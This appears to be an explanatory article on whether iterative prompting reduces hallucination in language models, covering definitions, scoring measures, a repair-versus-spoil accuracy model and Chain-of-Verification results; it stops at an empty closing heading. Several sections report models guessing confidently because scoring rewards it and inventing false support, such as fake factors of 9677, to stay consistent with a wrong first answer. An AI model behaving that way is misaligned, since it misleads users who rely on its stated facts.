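# Iterative prompting as a way to reduce hallucination in language models, and the evidence for it

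## What iterative prompting is and how its effect is measured

Iterative prompting means sending a language model more than one prompt about the same question, to test or improve its first answer. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it (the prompt). Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models can produce fluent, specific statements that are false, usually called hallucinations. Developers and companies recommend iterative prompting to reduce them. Whether it works depends partly on what one counts as a hallucination and what one measures.

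### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. If a model gives the wrong date for a researcher's birthday, the statement is false. If it summarizes a contract and includes a clause that the contract lacks, the statement is unsupported by the supplied text, regardless of what is true outside that text. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls the wrong date a factuality hallucination and the invented clause a faithfulness hallucination.

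A statement can be true but unfaithful to its source text. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), gives the example of a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document.

Bang and colleagues define hallucination as output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the user's input, so a factual error alone does not count. A model whose training data end in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. They separate the two problems because the remedies differ. Declining to answer prevents hallucinated content but adds no knowledge. The definition is hard to apply because few outsiders can inspect a commercial model's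 training data, and Bang and colleagues themselves have to assume that Wikipedia is in it. Terminology also varies between papers. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review, uses "extrinsic hallucination" for information that no provided evidence can verify, while Bang and colleagues use it for a conflict with the training data.

When the question is whether another prompt makes answers more reliable, an outdated answer does about as much harm as an invented one. The broad definition of hallucination is therefore more useful here, as long as the reader keeps track of whether each experiment checked answers against facts about the world or against a text.

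### The procedure and its four families

Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, write the procedure down compactly. Call the model $M$, the start prompt (the original question) $P$, and the re-prompt $I$. The first answer is $R_0 = M(P)$, and every later answer is

$$R_i = M(P, I, \{R_0, R_1, \dots, R_{i-1}\}), \quad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

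In each round, the model receives the question, the re-prompt and all of its earlier answers, and produces a new answer. After $N$ rounds, the user keeps $R_N$. The re-prompt can be as short as "Are you sure?", or it can repeat the question or ask for more supporting facts. Krishna and colleagues call each $R_i$ an "enhanced" response, but the formula doesn't guarantee that $R_N$ is better than $R_0$. The model receives its earlier answers whether they were right or wrong, and in Krishna and colleagues' tests, "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy.

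Companies also use the term more loosely. In *What is iterative prompting?*, a guide on IBM's website, Suruliraj uses it to describe a person reading the output and rewriting the prompt. For example, "Summarize this report" becomes a request for three bullet points on insights, risks and opportunities. Because this changes $P$ itself, a better second output may be the result of a better question, so it is little evidence of whether a model can repair its answer to the original one.

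One question can show how the main procedures differ. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for first author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The simplest response to "3 July" is to ask the model to reconsider, either by sending "Are you sure?" or by repeating the question. The model then answers again with its first answer in view. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction because the model gets no outside feedback. A second attempt might produce the right date if the model learned it. Otherwise, the best realistic outcome is that the model withdraws the date, but it may just as easily give another wrong one.

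Drafting, checking and rewriting suits longer answers. Suppose the model has written a short biography of Kalai that includes his birthday. In response to further prompts, it checks each claim in the draft and then writes a new version. In Chain-of-Verification, the model does this by writing and answering questions that test its draft. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for users of its Claude models, describes a variant for work with documents, in which the model looks for a direct quote to support each claim in its draft and removes any claim it can't support. If none of the supplied documents gave Kalai's birthday, the model would remove it, which would keep a wrong date out of the biography but wouldn't supply the right one.

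A user can also ask the same question many times in separate conversations and compare the answers. The three dates above are such a sample, and their disagreement is a fair sign that the model was guessing. A method called self-consistency keeps the most common answer, but there isn't one here because all three dates differ. Repeated sampling does not strictly fit the formula, since each answer is a fresh $R_0$ that the model produces without seeing the others, but Krishna and colleagues still count it as iterative prompting. If the model gave the same wrong date every time, comparing the answers would wrongly suggest that it knew the date.

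Finally, something outside the model can check the answer. A search engine looks up the birthday, or a person who knows Kalai supplies it, and the result goes into the next prompt. The model can then give the right date even if it never learned it. People seem to find this the natural way to check. Anthropic's *Discernment toolkit* draws on interviews with 129 participants in the company's Claude courses, for whom checking Claude's work most often meant comparing it with something external, such as sources, tests or other people. But when a search engine supplies the date, the correction is at least partly due to the search. To find out what the extra round contributed, an experimenter would have to give the model the same search results in a single prompt and compare the answers.

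### The measures

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It treats a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same, so guessing can only raise the score. A model that guesses a person's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, but it never earns a point by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests are scored this way, and that this is one reason hallucinations persist after training. Under this scoring, a re-prompt that led a model to stop guessing would not improve its accuracy and might lower it slightly.

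A test can avoid this by counting abstentions separately. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* presents a set of short factual questions. A grading model marks each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", and the share not attempted is the abstention rate. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the question set is itself in error, so small differences in scores mean little. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives these figures for two of its models. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The newer model made about two thirds fewer errors, with slightly fewer correct answers. This comparison was between two models and did not test a prompting method, but a re-prompt that encourages caution could produce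 the same pattern.

Precision and recall measure separately what accuracy combines. Precision is the share of a model's statements that are true, and recall is the share of the available true answers that the model gave. In the OpenAI figures, o4-mini was right on about 24% of the questions it attempted and gpt-5-thinking-mini on about 46%, so precision nearly doubled, while recall was similar for the two models, at 24% and 22% respectively.

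Long answers need a finer unit than right or wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a text into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and check each of them against a source such as Wikipedia. For a text $y$ with the set of atomic facts $A_y$ and a source $C$, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{|A_y|},$$

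and a model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts to which it responds. When Min and colleagues had people check biographies in this way, ChatGPT, in its version of the time, scored 58%. The measure assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all of these assumptions.

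FActScore measures only precision. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely supported but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A model can also raise its score by writing less, or by declining difficult prompts, which are then excluded from the average. In the same study, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, though GPT-4 wrote about 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts alongside the score. A claim about iterative prompting that omits these figures is hard to interpret.

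Human annotation cost four dollars per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic judge, a language model that checks claims against retrieved Wikipedia passages. The best versions came within two percentage points of the human score, but which version was best depended on the model that had written the text. When ChatGPT was the judge, most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. A gain of a point or two after a rewrite could therefore come from the judge's errors rather than from better accuracy.

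Calibration error concerns confidence. It is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Krishna and colleagues take the probability that the model assigns to its answer as its confidence and sort the answers into ten bins by that number. For each bin $b$ they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

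where $n_b$ is the number of answers in the bin and $n$ the total. If a model is on average 85% confident in a hundred answers and sixty of them are right, that bin has a gap of 25 points. This matters for re-prompting because a second pass can leave a model equally wrong and more confident.

The remaining measure counts the answers that change. A re-prompt can turn a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one, which Krishna and colleagues call correct and incorrect flips. The change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the two counts. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and "Are you sure?" then repairs ten answers and spoils ten. Accuracy is still 60%, even though the re-prompt spoiled one in six of the correct answers. A change from 3 July to 15 June belongs in neither count, since both dates are wrong. Krishna and colleagues count flips from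 one round to the next, not from the first answer to the last, so an answer that goes back and forth is counted several times.

### Three ways to halve hallucinations

Suppose a user asks for ten particular facts about a historical figure, and the model supplies ten claims, of which six are true and four false. (The example is invented.) The user then applies some form of iterative prompting and finds two false claims where there were four. Hallucinations have halved. The final answer could be any of these:

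| Final answer | True | False | Missing | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, for comparison | 6 | 4 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Two errors corrected | 8 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Two errors deleted | 6 | 2 | 2 | 75% | 60% |
| Six claims withheld | 2 | 2 | 6 | 50% | 20% |

Only the corrected answer gives the user more true information than the draft did. Deletion has a smaller benefit, since it leaves the same six true claims with fewer false ones. The model that withheld six claims removed four true ones along with two false ones, so a smaller share of its remaining claims is true than in the draft.

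Precision is enough to identify that last case, but not every case like it. If the model had kept four true claims and one false one, precision would be 80%, the same as in the corrected answer, even though half of the content was gone. Additions can also mislead. If a search supplied ten more true claims and the four errors remained, the share of false claims would fall from 40% to 20% without any correction. Telling these cases apart requires counting the true, false and missing claims before and after revision.

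### The claim, and what it requires

For iterative prompting, Anthropic's guide recommends feeding Claude's outputs into follow-up prompts that ask it to verify or expand on earlier statements, which "can catch and correct inconsistencies". It also recommends running the same prompt several times, because disagreement between the outputs could indicate hallucination. In the October 2025 version, Anthropic wrote that the guide's techniques "significantly reduce hallucinations" without eliminating them. That claim covers all the techniques together, including permission to say "I don't know" and the use of direct quotes, so it doesn't show how much the follow-up prompts contribute. Suruliraj lists "reduced hallucinations" as a key benefit of iterative prompting but offers no evidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*,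 count self-verification through consistency among the effective mitigations, alongside retrieval and tool use, but add that hallucination persists in the best models.

A decent argument for iterative prompting is that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Kalai and colleagues (2025) formalise a version of this, showing that a model's error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when used to sort valid statements from invalid ones. This seems to leave room for a model to detect a mistake it has just made. However, the result concerns models straight after the first stage of training and does not directly address re-prompting. It is also least encouraging for facts like birthdays, where there is no pattern to learn and the model sorts statements poorly too.

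For iterative prompting to reduce hallucination, a re-prompt has to affect wrong answers in particular. If it makes the model equally likely to change right and wrong answers, a model that starts out mostly right will tend to get worse. False answers also have to be inconsistent, because a check for contradictions misses an error that the model repeats every time. Correcting an error requires the right information, either from what the model learned but failed to use or from an outside source. Without that information, the procedure can at most delete the claim or abstain, which may be enough for someone preparing a medical leaflet but is of little use to someone who needed the date. The gain also has to hold across models and subjects, because people will follow the advice with whatever model they have.

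## The theory of when another pass makes answers more accurate

A re-prompt corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. A model that starts with more right answers has fewer to correct and more to spoil, so the same re-prompt can make a weak model more accurate and a strong one less accurate. Simple algebra gives the initial accuracy above which re-prompting does more harm than good.

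### Repairing and spoiling answers

Let $p$ be the share of questions that a model gets right at first. The re-prompt repairs a share $c$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $r$ of the right ones. Afterwards, the right answers are those that survived plus those that the re-prompt repaired:

$$p' = p(1-r) + (1-p)c.$$

Accuracy therefore changes by $(1-p)c - pr$, and the pass helps only if

$$\frac{c}{r} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

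If a model is right half the time, another pass improves accuracy when the repair rate (the share of wrong answers it corrects) is higher than the spoiling rate (the share of right answers it makes wrong). The repair rate has to be more than about 2.3 times the spoiling rate at 70% accuracy, nine times at 90% and nineteen times at 95%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect and notes that it matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

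Suppose a re-prompt corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. Over 100 questions, a model that starts at 40% accuracy keeps 36 of its 40 right answers and gains 12, so its accuracy rises to 48%. A model that starts at 70% keeps 63 of its 70 right answers and gains 6, so its accuracy falls to 69%, even though the re-prompt is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

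If the two rates stay the same in every round, accuracy after $t$ rounds is

$$p_t = p^* + (1-c-r)^t\,(p_0 - p^*), \qquad p^* = \frac{c}{c+r}.$$

In the example, the limit $p^*$ is 67%, and each round closes 30% of the remaining gap. The weaker model goes from 40% to 48%, then 54%, and the stronger one from 70% to 69%, then 68%. Both approach the same limit despite their different starting accuracies. Individual answers keep changing even at the limit, where the re-prompt spoils about 7% of all answers in each round and repairs as many, so which questions the model gets right depends on when the user stops.

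How impressive a repair rate is also depends on the kind of question. Repairing 30% of wrong answers would be impressive on questions about people's birthdays, but it is unremarkable on yes/no questions. Suppose a model changes a random share of its answers. On yes/no questions, every changed wrong answer becomes right, so $c = r$ and accuracy drifts towards 50%. With four options, it drifts towards 25%. On birthdays, a random change almost never produces the right date, but it always makes a correct answer wrong.

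### How well the formulas fit

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived the one-pass formula and measured its terms for eleven models. Their "Confidence Level" is $1-r$ and their "Critique Score" is $c$. They re-prompted each model by repeating the question. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, the small open model Llama3-8B-Instruct repaired 44.9% of its wrong answers and spoiled 8.3% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo started at 93.6%, repaired 23.9% of its wrong answers and spoiled 3.2% of its right ones. Its repair rate was about 7.5 times its spoiling rate, but at that starting accuracy it needed a ratio of nearly 15 to break even, so its accuracy fell to 92.1%.

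The formula has to reproduce these accuracies exactly, because for a single pass it's an identity, true of any set of answers before and after. The match is therefore no evidence for it. The results were more interesting when Yang and colleagues changed the re-prompt. In one version they encouraged Llama3-8B-Instruct to trust its answer, and in another they urged it to look for errors. The table gives the rates for each version on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which the model started at 62.3% accuracy. The last two columns follow from the formulas.

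| Re-prompt | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after one pass | Limit if rates stay constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question again | 29.8% | 14.0% | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| Encourages confidence | 8.9% | 3.9% | 63.2% | 69.5% |
| Encourages criticism | 62.3% | 45.4% | 57.5% | 57.8% |

The critical prompt more than doubled the repair rate but left the model less accurate than if it had not been asked again. On all three datasets used to test these prompts, encouraging criticism made the model correct more of its wrong answers but also abandon more of its right ones, and encouraging confidence had the opposite effect. The wording mostly changed how readily the model gave up an answer, and had much less effect on its ability to tell which answers to give up. Further training did somewhat better. Llama2-7B, trained on examples of right answers to keep and wrong answers to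 replace, improved on both rates in two of three datasets, compared with the same model after ordinary training on the task.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the formula for repeated rounds in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated $p$, $c$ and $r$ from one round, computed the predicted curve, and compared it with the results of five actual rounds. The two curves are close in the cases they plot. However, they ran only some of the 64 combinations of their eight models and eight datasets, and they judged the fit by eye from overlaid curves, without measuring the prediction error.

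In one experiment, they set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct at values from 0% to 100% by supplying the first answers themselves. Accuracy moved to the same final value each time, so when all the first answers were correct, re-asking made some of them wrong. With "Are you sure?" as the re-prompt on GSM8k, accuracy fell round by round towards a limit below its starting point. They also simulated a perfect checker that stops the process as soon as an answer is right. This sets $r$ to zero, and accuracy climbs towards 100% as long as $c$ is above zero. Any experiment that uses the correct answers to decide when to stop has the same advantage.

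The theory puts a limit on accuracy, but that limit can be well above a model's starting accuracy. For Llama3-8B-Instruct on GSM8k, the rates above give a limit of about 84%, against a starting accuracy of 71%. Yang and colleagues write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", which seems too strong.

### When the rates change from round to round

Constant rates are a convenient assumption, but there are good reasons to doubt it. The prompt in the 2025 experiments included only the model's latest answer, whereas in an ordinary conversation it includes all of them, as in the formula from Krishna and colleagues. A model that has already changed its answer twice may behave differently from one that hasn't.

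Questions also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are slips that it repairs 40% of the time in each round, and the other half are mistakes that it never repairs. The first round then repairs 20% of the errors. Slips make up only three eighths of the errors that remain, so the repair rate drops to 15% in the second round and keeps falling, ignoring any right answers that the model has changed to wrong ones. An accuracy limit calculated from the first round's repair rate would therefore be too high.

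The kinds of errors models make may explain why some keep improving for more rounds than others. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model gained little after the first round, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept correcting errors through the third. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. A model can fix a miscalculation by redoing it, but that doesn't help if the model set the problem up wrongly. This explanation is plausible, though a comparison of so few models can't establish it.

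The rate at which revision spoils correct answers can also change from round to round. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models became much worse at recognising their correct answers in later rounds, so they kept revising them until they became wrong. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in open-ended answers, where revisions fixed errors early on but spoiled a growing number of answers later. On multiple-choice questions, models rarely changed a wrong choice. In both formats, accuracy usually levelled off after one or two rounds.

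*Correction and Corruption* (2026) nonetheless uses the two-rate accounting to study multi-step procedures besides self-revision, and notes that Liu and Meng (2026) independently defined the same pair of rates. The condition for a single pass holds however the rates change in later passes, but the long-run limit is best treated as a rough guide.

### Deleting claims instead of repairing them

A checker that only deletes claims follows different rules. Let $p$ now be the share of claims in a draft that are true. The checker removes a share $d$ of the false claims and, by mistake, a share $w$ of the true ones. The precision of what remains is

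$$p' = \frac{p(1-w)}{p(1-w) + (1-p)(1-d)}.$$

If a draft has 50 true and 50 false claims, and a checker removes 60% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones, 40 true and 20 false claims remain. Precision rises from 50% to 67%, but the reader loses a fifth of the true claims.

Precision rises whenever $d$ is larger than $w$, however good the draft was, so the checker only has to delete false claims at a higher rate than true ones. This condition is much easier to meet than the one for repairs, which becomes harder to meet as the model improves. That is a reason to expect methods that delete claims to show gains in precision more reliably than methods that revise answers.

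The better the draft, the more true claims the checker removes for each false one. If 90 of 100 claims are true, the same checker removes 18 true claims and 6 false ones. Precision rises from 90% to about 95%, but the text shrinks by about a quarter.

### Why a second pass could help without new information

None of this explains why another pass would repair more answers than it spoils. A model doesn't always use what it has learned, and there are several ways another prompt might help it do so, even without adding new information.

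A model may answer a narrow question more accurately than one that calls for a long answer. A model listing politicians born in New York has to produce names, keep to the topic and get each birthplace right, whereas it needs to retrieve only one fact to say where a given politician was born. In the Chain-of-Verification experiments, about 17% of the names in a model's lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of such narrow questions correctly.

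An early mistake can also lead a model to make more. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested this on ChatGPT and GPT-4 with three sets of 500 yes/no questions, which asked whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. These questions take several steps to work out, but both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT averaged 40% accuracy and GPT-4 averaged 17%, and both went on to invent support for their wrong answers. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9677 is prime and offered 13 × 745 as its factors.

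Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about the false claims from these explanations in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. So GPT-4 could tell that 13 does not divide 9677, but had claimed otherwise to stay consistent with its first word. This is the best argument for checking claims in a separate prompt that leaves out the draft. Asking "Are you sure?" keeps the mistaken answer in the context, where it can influence the next one.

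These figures correspond to $d$ in the deletion formula, but there is no matching figure for $w$ because the models judged only false claims. A model that rejected nearly every claim would have scored well but been useless as a checker. The questions were also designed to provoke snowballing, so the effect could be much weaker in ordinary use.

Reducing these errors didn't require a second pass either. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the original question, the models made no errors on the senator questions and far fewer on the other two sets. When GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, though, its reasoning contained a false claim about 95% of the time that it could reject when asked about it separately. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering by default, so a re-prompt should have less of this weakness to fix.

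Working through more steps also helps when the question contains everything the model needs. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. More steps also help when a model checks a summary against its source, because it can consult the text. A second pass may also do little harm when an answer is easy to test. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) saw few correct answers turned wrong on logic puzzles whose solutions a model can check line by line.

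Models also contain some information about whether their answers are correct. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites several studies in which researchers could identify hallucinations from a model's internal state, from the probabilities it gave to words, or by asking it further questions. When the first answer doesn't show the model's uncertainty, a second prompt could lead the model to correct the answer or say "I don't know".

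### Errors that pass their own check

These arguments all depend on the model treating a claim differently the second time. If the model makes the same error every time, the repair rate is close to zero, and a checker that relies on the same model won't catch the error. DeepSeek-V3's letter counts are close to this case. They varied between attempts, but a vote among the ten answers would still have picked a wrong one.

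*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined consistent errors, which models repeat across many samples. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent ones, or more. All four types of detection method tested had serious trouble with consistent errors. As models grow, then, more of their remaining errors are the kind that self-checking misses. But different models often made different consistent errors, and detection improved when it also used evidence from a second model's internal state. A check by another model can therefore be more useful than a further check by the first.

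Consistent errors also limit what repeated deletion can do. After one pass, the draft in the earlier example had 40 true and 20 false claims. If a second check removed another 60% of the false claims and a fifth of the true ones, precision would rise from 67% to 80%. But if the model consistently judges the 20 remaining false claims to be true, the check removes only true claims, leaving 32 true and 20 false, and precision falls to 62%.

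Some such errors come from the training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that large text collections contain many mistakes, which models reproduce. A popular misconception appears often in the text, so a model is likely to repeat it with confidence.

### What theory proves about rare facts

Other errors come from facts that were barely in the training text, or not there at all. Kalai and Vempala prove a lower limit on these for models fresh from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Leaving out terms that are small for large training sets, their result is

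$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \text{share of facts seen exactly once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration}.$$

A statistical argument that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of the training data made up of facts seen only once to estimate how often a new fact will be one that the data never contained. A calibrated model (one whose probabilities match how often things occur in real text) has to assign about that much probability to facts it hasn't seen. It can't tell which of the unseen possibilities are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

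The proof assumes training data without errors, at most one fact per document, and no prompt. *Innovation* (2026) notes that it also defines truth only by the training source, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain. The result also doesn't cover every kind of fact. Book and article titles usually appear many times, and arithmetic follows rules, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. When a model does invent a reference, the right one may have been in its training data, and a second prompt might recover it.

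Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, such a model should give wrong answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. The result still applies only to calibrated models that have had just the first stage of training. Later training can reduce hallucination while making the model less calibrated. A system that answers only from a fixed list or a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

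If a person's birthday was never in the training data, prompting the model again can't supply it, and can at best get the model to withdraw the date it gave.

### Judging statements and rewarding guesses

The theorem from Kalai and colleagues that links errors in writing to errors in judging seems more encouraging. For a model without prompts, where $V$ is the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors, it reads

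$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, $\delta$ measures miscalibration, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the error rate when the model's probabilities are used to sort statements into valid ones and errors. The "judge" is a rule that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, without prompting the model for a verdict. Half of the statements are valid, and half are errors drawn at random.

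A self-check is a harder test because the model has to catch errors it has just written, which tend to be the ones it finds most probable. Under the theorem's rule, a false statement counts as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, so the model's most confident mistakes pass the check. The theorem also shows only that a model with poor judgement is guaranteed to write many errors. It doesn't show that a model that writes many errors is any better at judging them, so it allows for useful self-checking but doesn't prove that any exists.

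Kalai and colleagues' point that scoring rewards guessing over "I don't know" bears more directly on prompting. Nine of ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model in the question itself to answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, which is nine points at $t = 0.9$. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds $t$.

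The same threshold determines whether the deletions were worthwhile. In the draft with 90 true claims out of 100, the checker removed 18 true claims and 6 false ones, so 75% of what it removed was true. Those deletions help a user who wants to see only claims that are at least 90% likely to be true, but hurt one who would accept 60%. Asking "Are you sure?" doesn't tell the model which threshold the user has. A re-prompt can state it, but the theory doesn't predict whether a model that has learned to guess will comply. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because under the usual scoring a guess still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

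## Experiments on drafting an answer, checking it and rewriting it

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tested Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), in which a model questions its own draft and then rewrites it. They tested it on lists, short factual answers and biographies, and on all three, a larger share of the model's statements was true after the rewrite. Most of the gain came from removing false claims, but the model also removed some true ones. On short answers, it also added correct answers that were missing from its draft. Later tests on newer models used other tasks and had mixed results.

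### The four steps

Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the method with a request that ChatGPT got wrong, which was to name some politicians born in New York. The model first drafts a list that begins with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. It then receives the request and the draft, and writes questions to check the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?". It answers that Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens, which is part of New York City, and Bloomberg in Boston. Finally, it receives the request, the draft and the questions with their answers, and writes a new list, which omits Clinton and Bloomberg and starts with Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

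The method uses no search engine or second model. The model could give the correct birthplaces but didn't use them in its draft. Clinton represented New York in the Senate and Bloomberg was the city's mayor, so both names seem plausible in a list of New York politicians. The error becomes apparent only when someone asks about the birthplace on its own.

For biographies, the rewriting prompt introduces the answers to the checking questions with the words "From another source", although they come from the same model. This wording may make the model more likely to abandon its draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not compare it with a prompt that describes the answers accurately.

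### Why hiding the draft matters

The method has four versions, which differ mainly in what the prompt contains when the model answers the checking questions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in the prompt. If the draft gives Clinton's birthplace as New York, the model may repeat that. In the two-step version, the model answers the questions in a new prompt that contains the questions but not the draft. The factored version uses a separate prompt for each question, so a wrong answer to one can't influence the next.

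The factor-and-revise version adds an explicit comparison. After answering the questions separately, the model receives each fact from the draft next to the matching answer and labels the fact consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent. The prompt's worked examples repeat consistent facts, keep only the consistent part of partially consistent ones, and omit inconsistent ones. The model could still use the checking answers to correct the draft when rewriting it, but the labels steer it towards deletion.

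If a checking question doesn't match the claim in the draft, the rewrite can lose a true fact. In an example from Dhuliawala and colleagues, the draft mentions the American annexation of Texas in 1845, the checking question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. Both dates are correct because they belong to different events, but Dhuliawala and colleagues write that the comparison should detect an inconsistency.

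The snowballing experiments suggested that hiding the draft should make the model less likely to repeat its errors, and the results support this. On the easier lists, the joint version, which keeps the draft in view, raised precision from 0.17 to 0.29, and the versions that hid the draft reached 0.32 and 0.36. On the harder lists, the joint version raised precision only from 0.12 to 0.15, and the versions that hid the draft reached 0.21 and 0.22. Most of the gain on the harder lists therefore came from hiding the draft, whereas on the easier lists the checking questions helped considerably even with the draft in view.

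### The experiments and their results

Dhuliawala and colleagues used Llama 65B, an open model trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so they included worked examples of answers, checking questions and rewrites in the prompts. The baseline was the same model with worked examples of answers but without the checking steps.

The experiments used four tasks. Two asked for lists. The easier one had 56 questions built from Wikidata, a public database, such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?". The harder one had 55 questions based on Wikipedia's categories, such as Mexican animated horror films or the endemic orchids of Vietnam. The third task had 418 questions that asked for short answers with several parts, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year. Its measure was F1, which combines precision and recall in one number and is high only if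 both are. The fourth task was to write biographies, which an automatic judge scored with FActScore.

| Task | Measure | No checking | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor and revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier lists | Precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Harder lists | Precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |
| Short answers | F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Biographies | FActScore | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 | 71.4 |

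Every version beat the baseline on every task. It is less certain which version is best, because the list tests are small and the results don't include margins of error. On the easier lists, the two-step and factored versions kept the same number of correct names and differed by about six wrong names in total across the 56 questions.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested Llama 2 70B Chat, a related model trained to follow instructions, without giving it worked examples. It did worse than plain Llama 65B on all four tasks. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt didn't help. Precision on the easier lists fell from 0.12 to 0.08, and FActScore stayed at about 41. The same sentence had removed most of the errors on the questions about primes, senators and flights, but working through steps does little to help a model recall where somebody was born.

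### Open questions and yes/no questions

The model answered only about 70% of the questions on single names correctly, but a rough calculation shows why that was enough to improve lists that were only about 17% right. Suppose the model gives the right birthplace 70% of the time, whoever the person is. The check then keeps about 70% of the politicians who were born in New York, and it keeps one born elsewhere only when the model wrongly answers New York. The actual results were close to this, as the lists from the two-step version contained 64% as many right names as the drafts and 23% as many wrong ones.

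This works only with open questions. If the question is "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?", the model can be wrong only by saying yes, which keeps the error in the list. Models also seem to lean towards yes. When Dhuliawala and colleagues asked ChatGPT where John F. Kennedy Jr. was born, it correctly answered Washington, D.C. When they asked whether he was born in Boston, it said yes, but then named a hospital in Washington as his birthplace.

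On the harder lists, the factored version reached a precision of 0.22 with open questions, 0.19 with yes/no questions, and 0.16 with a fixed template that asked whether each entry answered the original question. The joint version reached 0.15 with both open and yes/no questions. These are small differences on 55 questions, but they agree with the examples from ChatGPT. They also suggest that repeating a claim and asking whether it is true, the most natural way to check a chatbot's answer, works less well than asking an open question.

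### What the gains consist of

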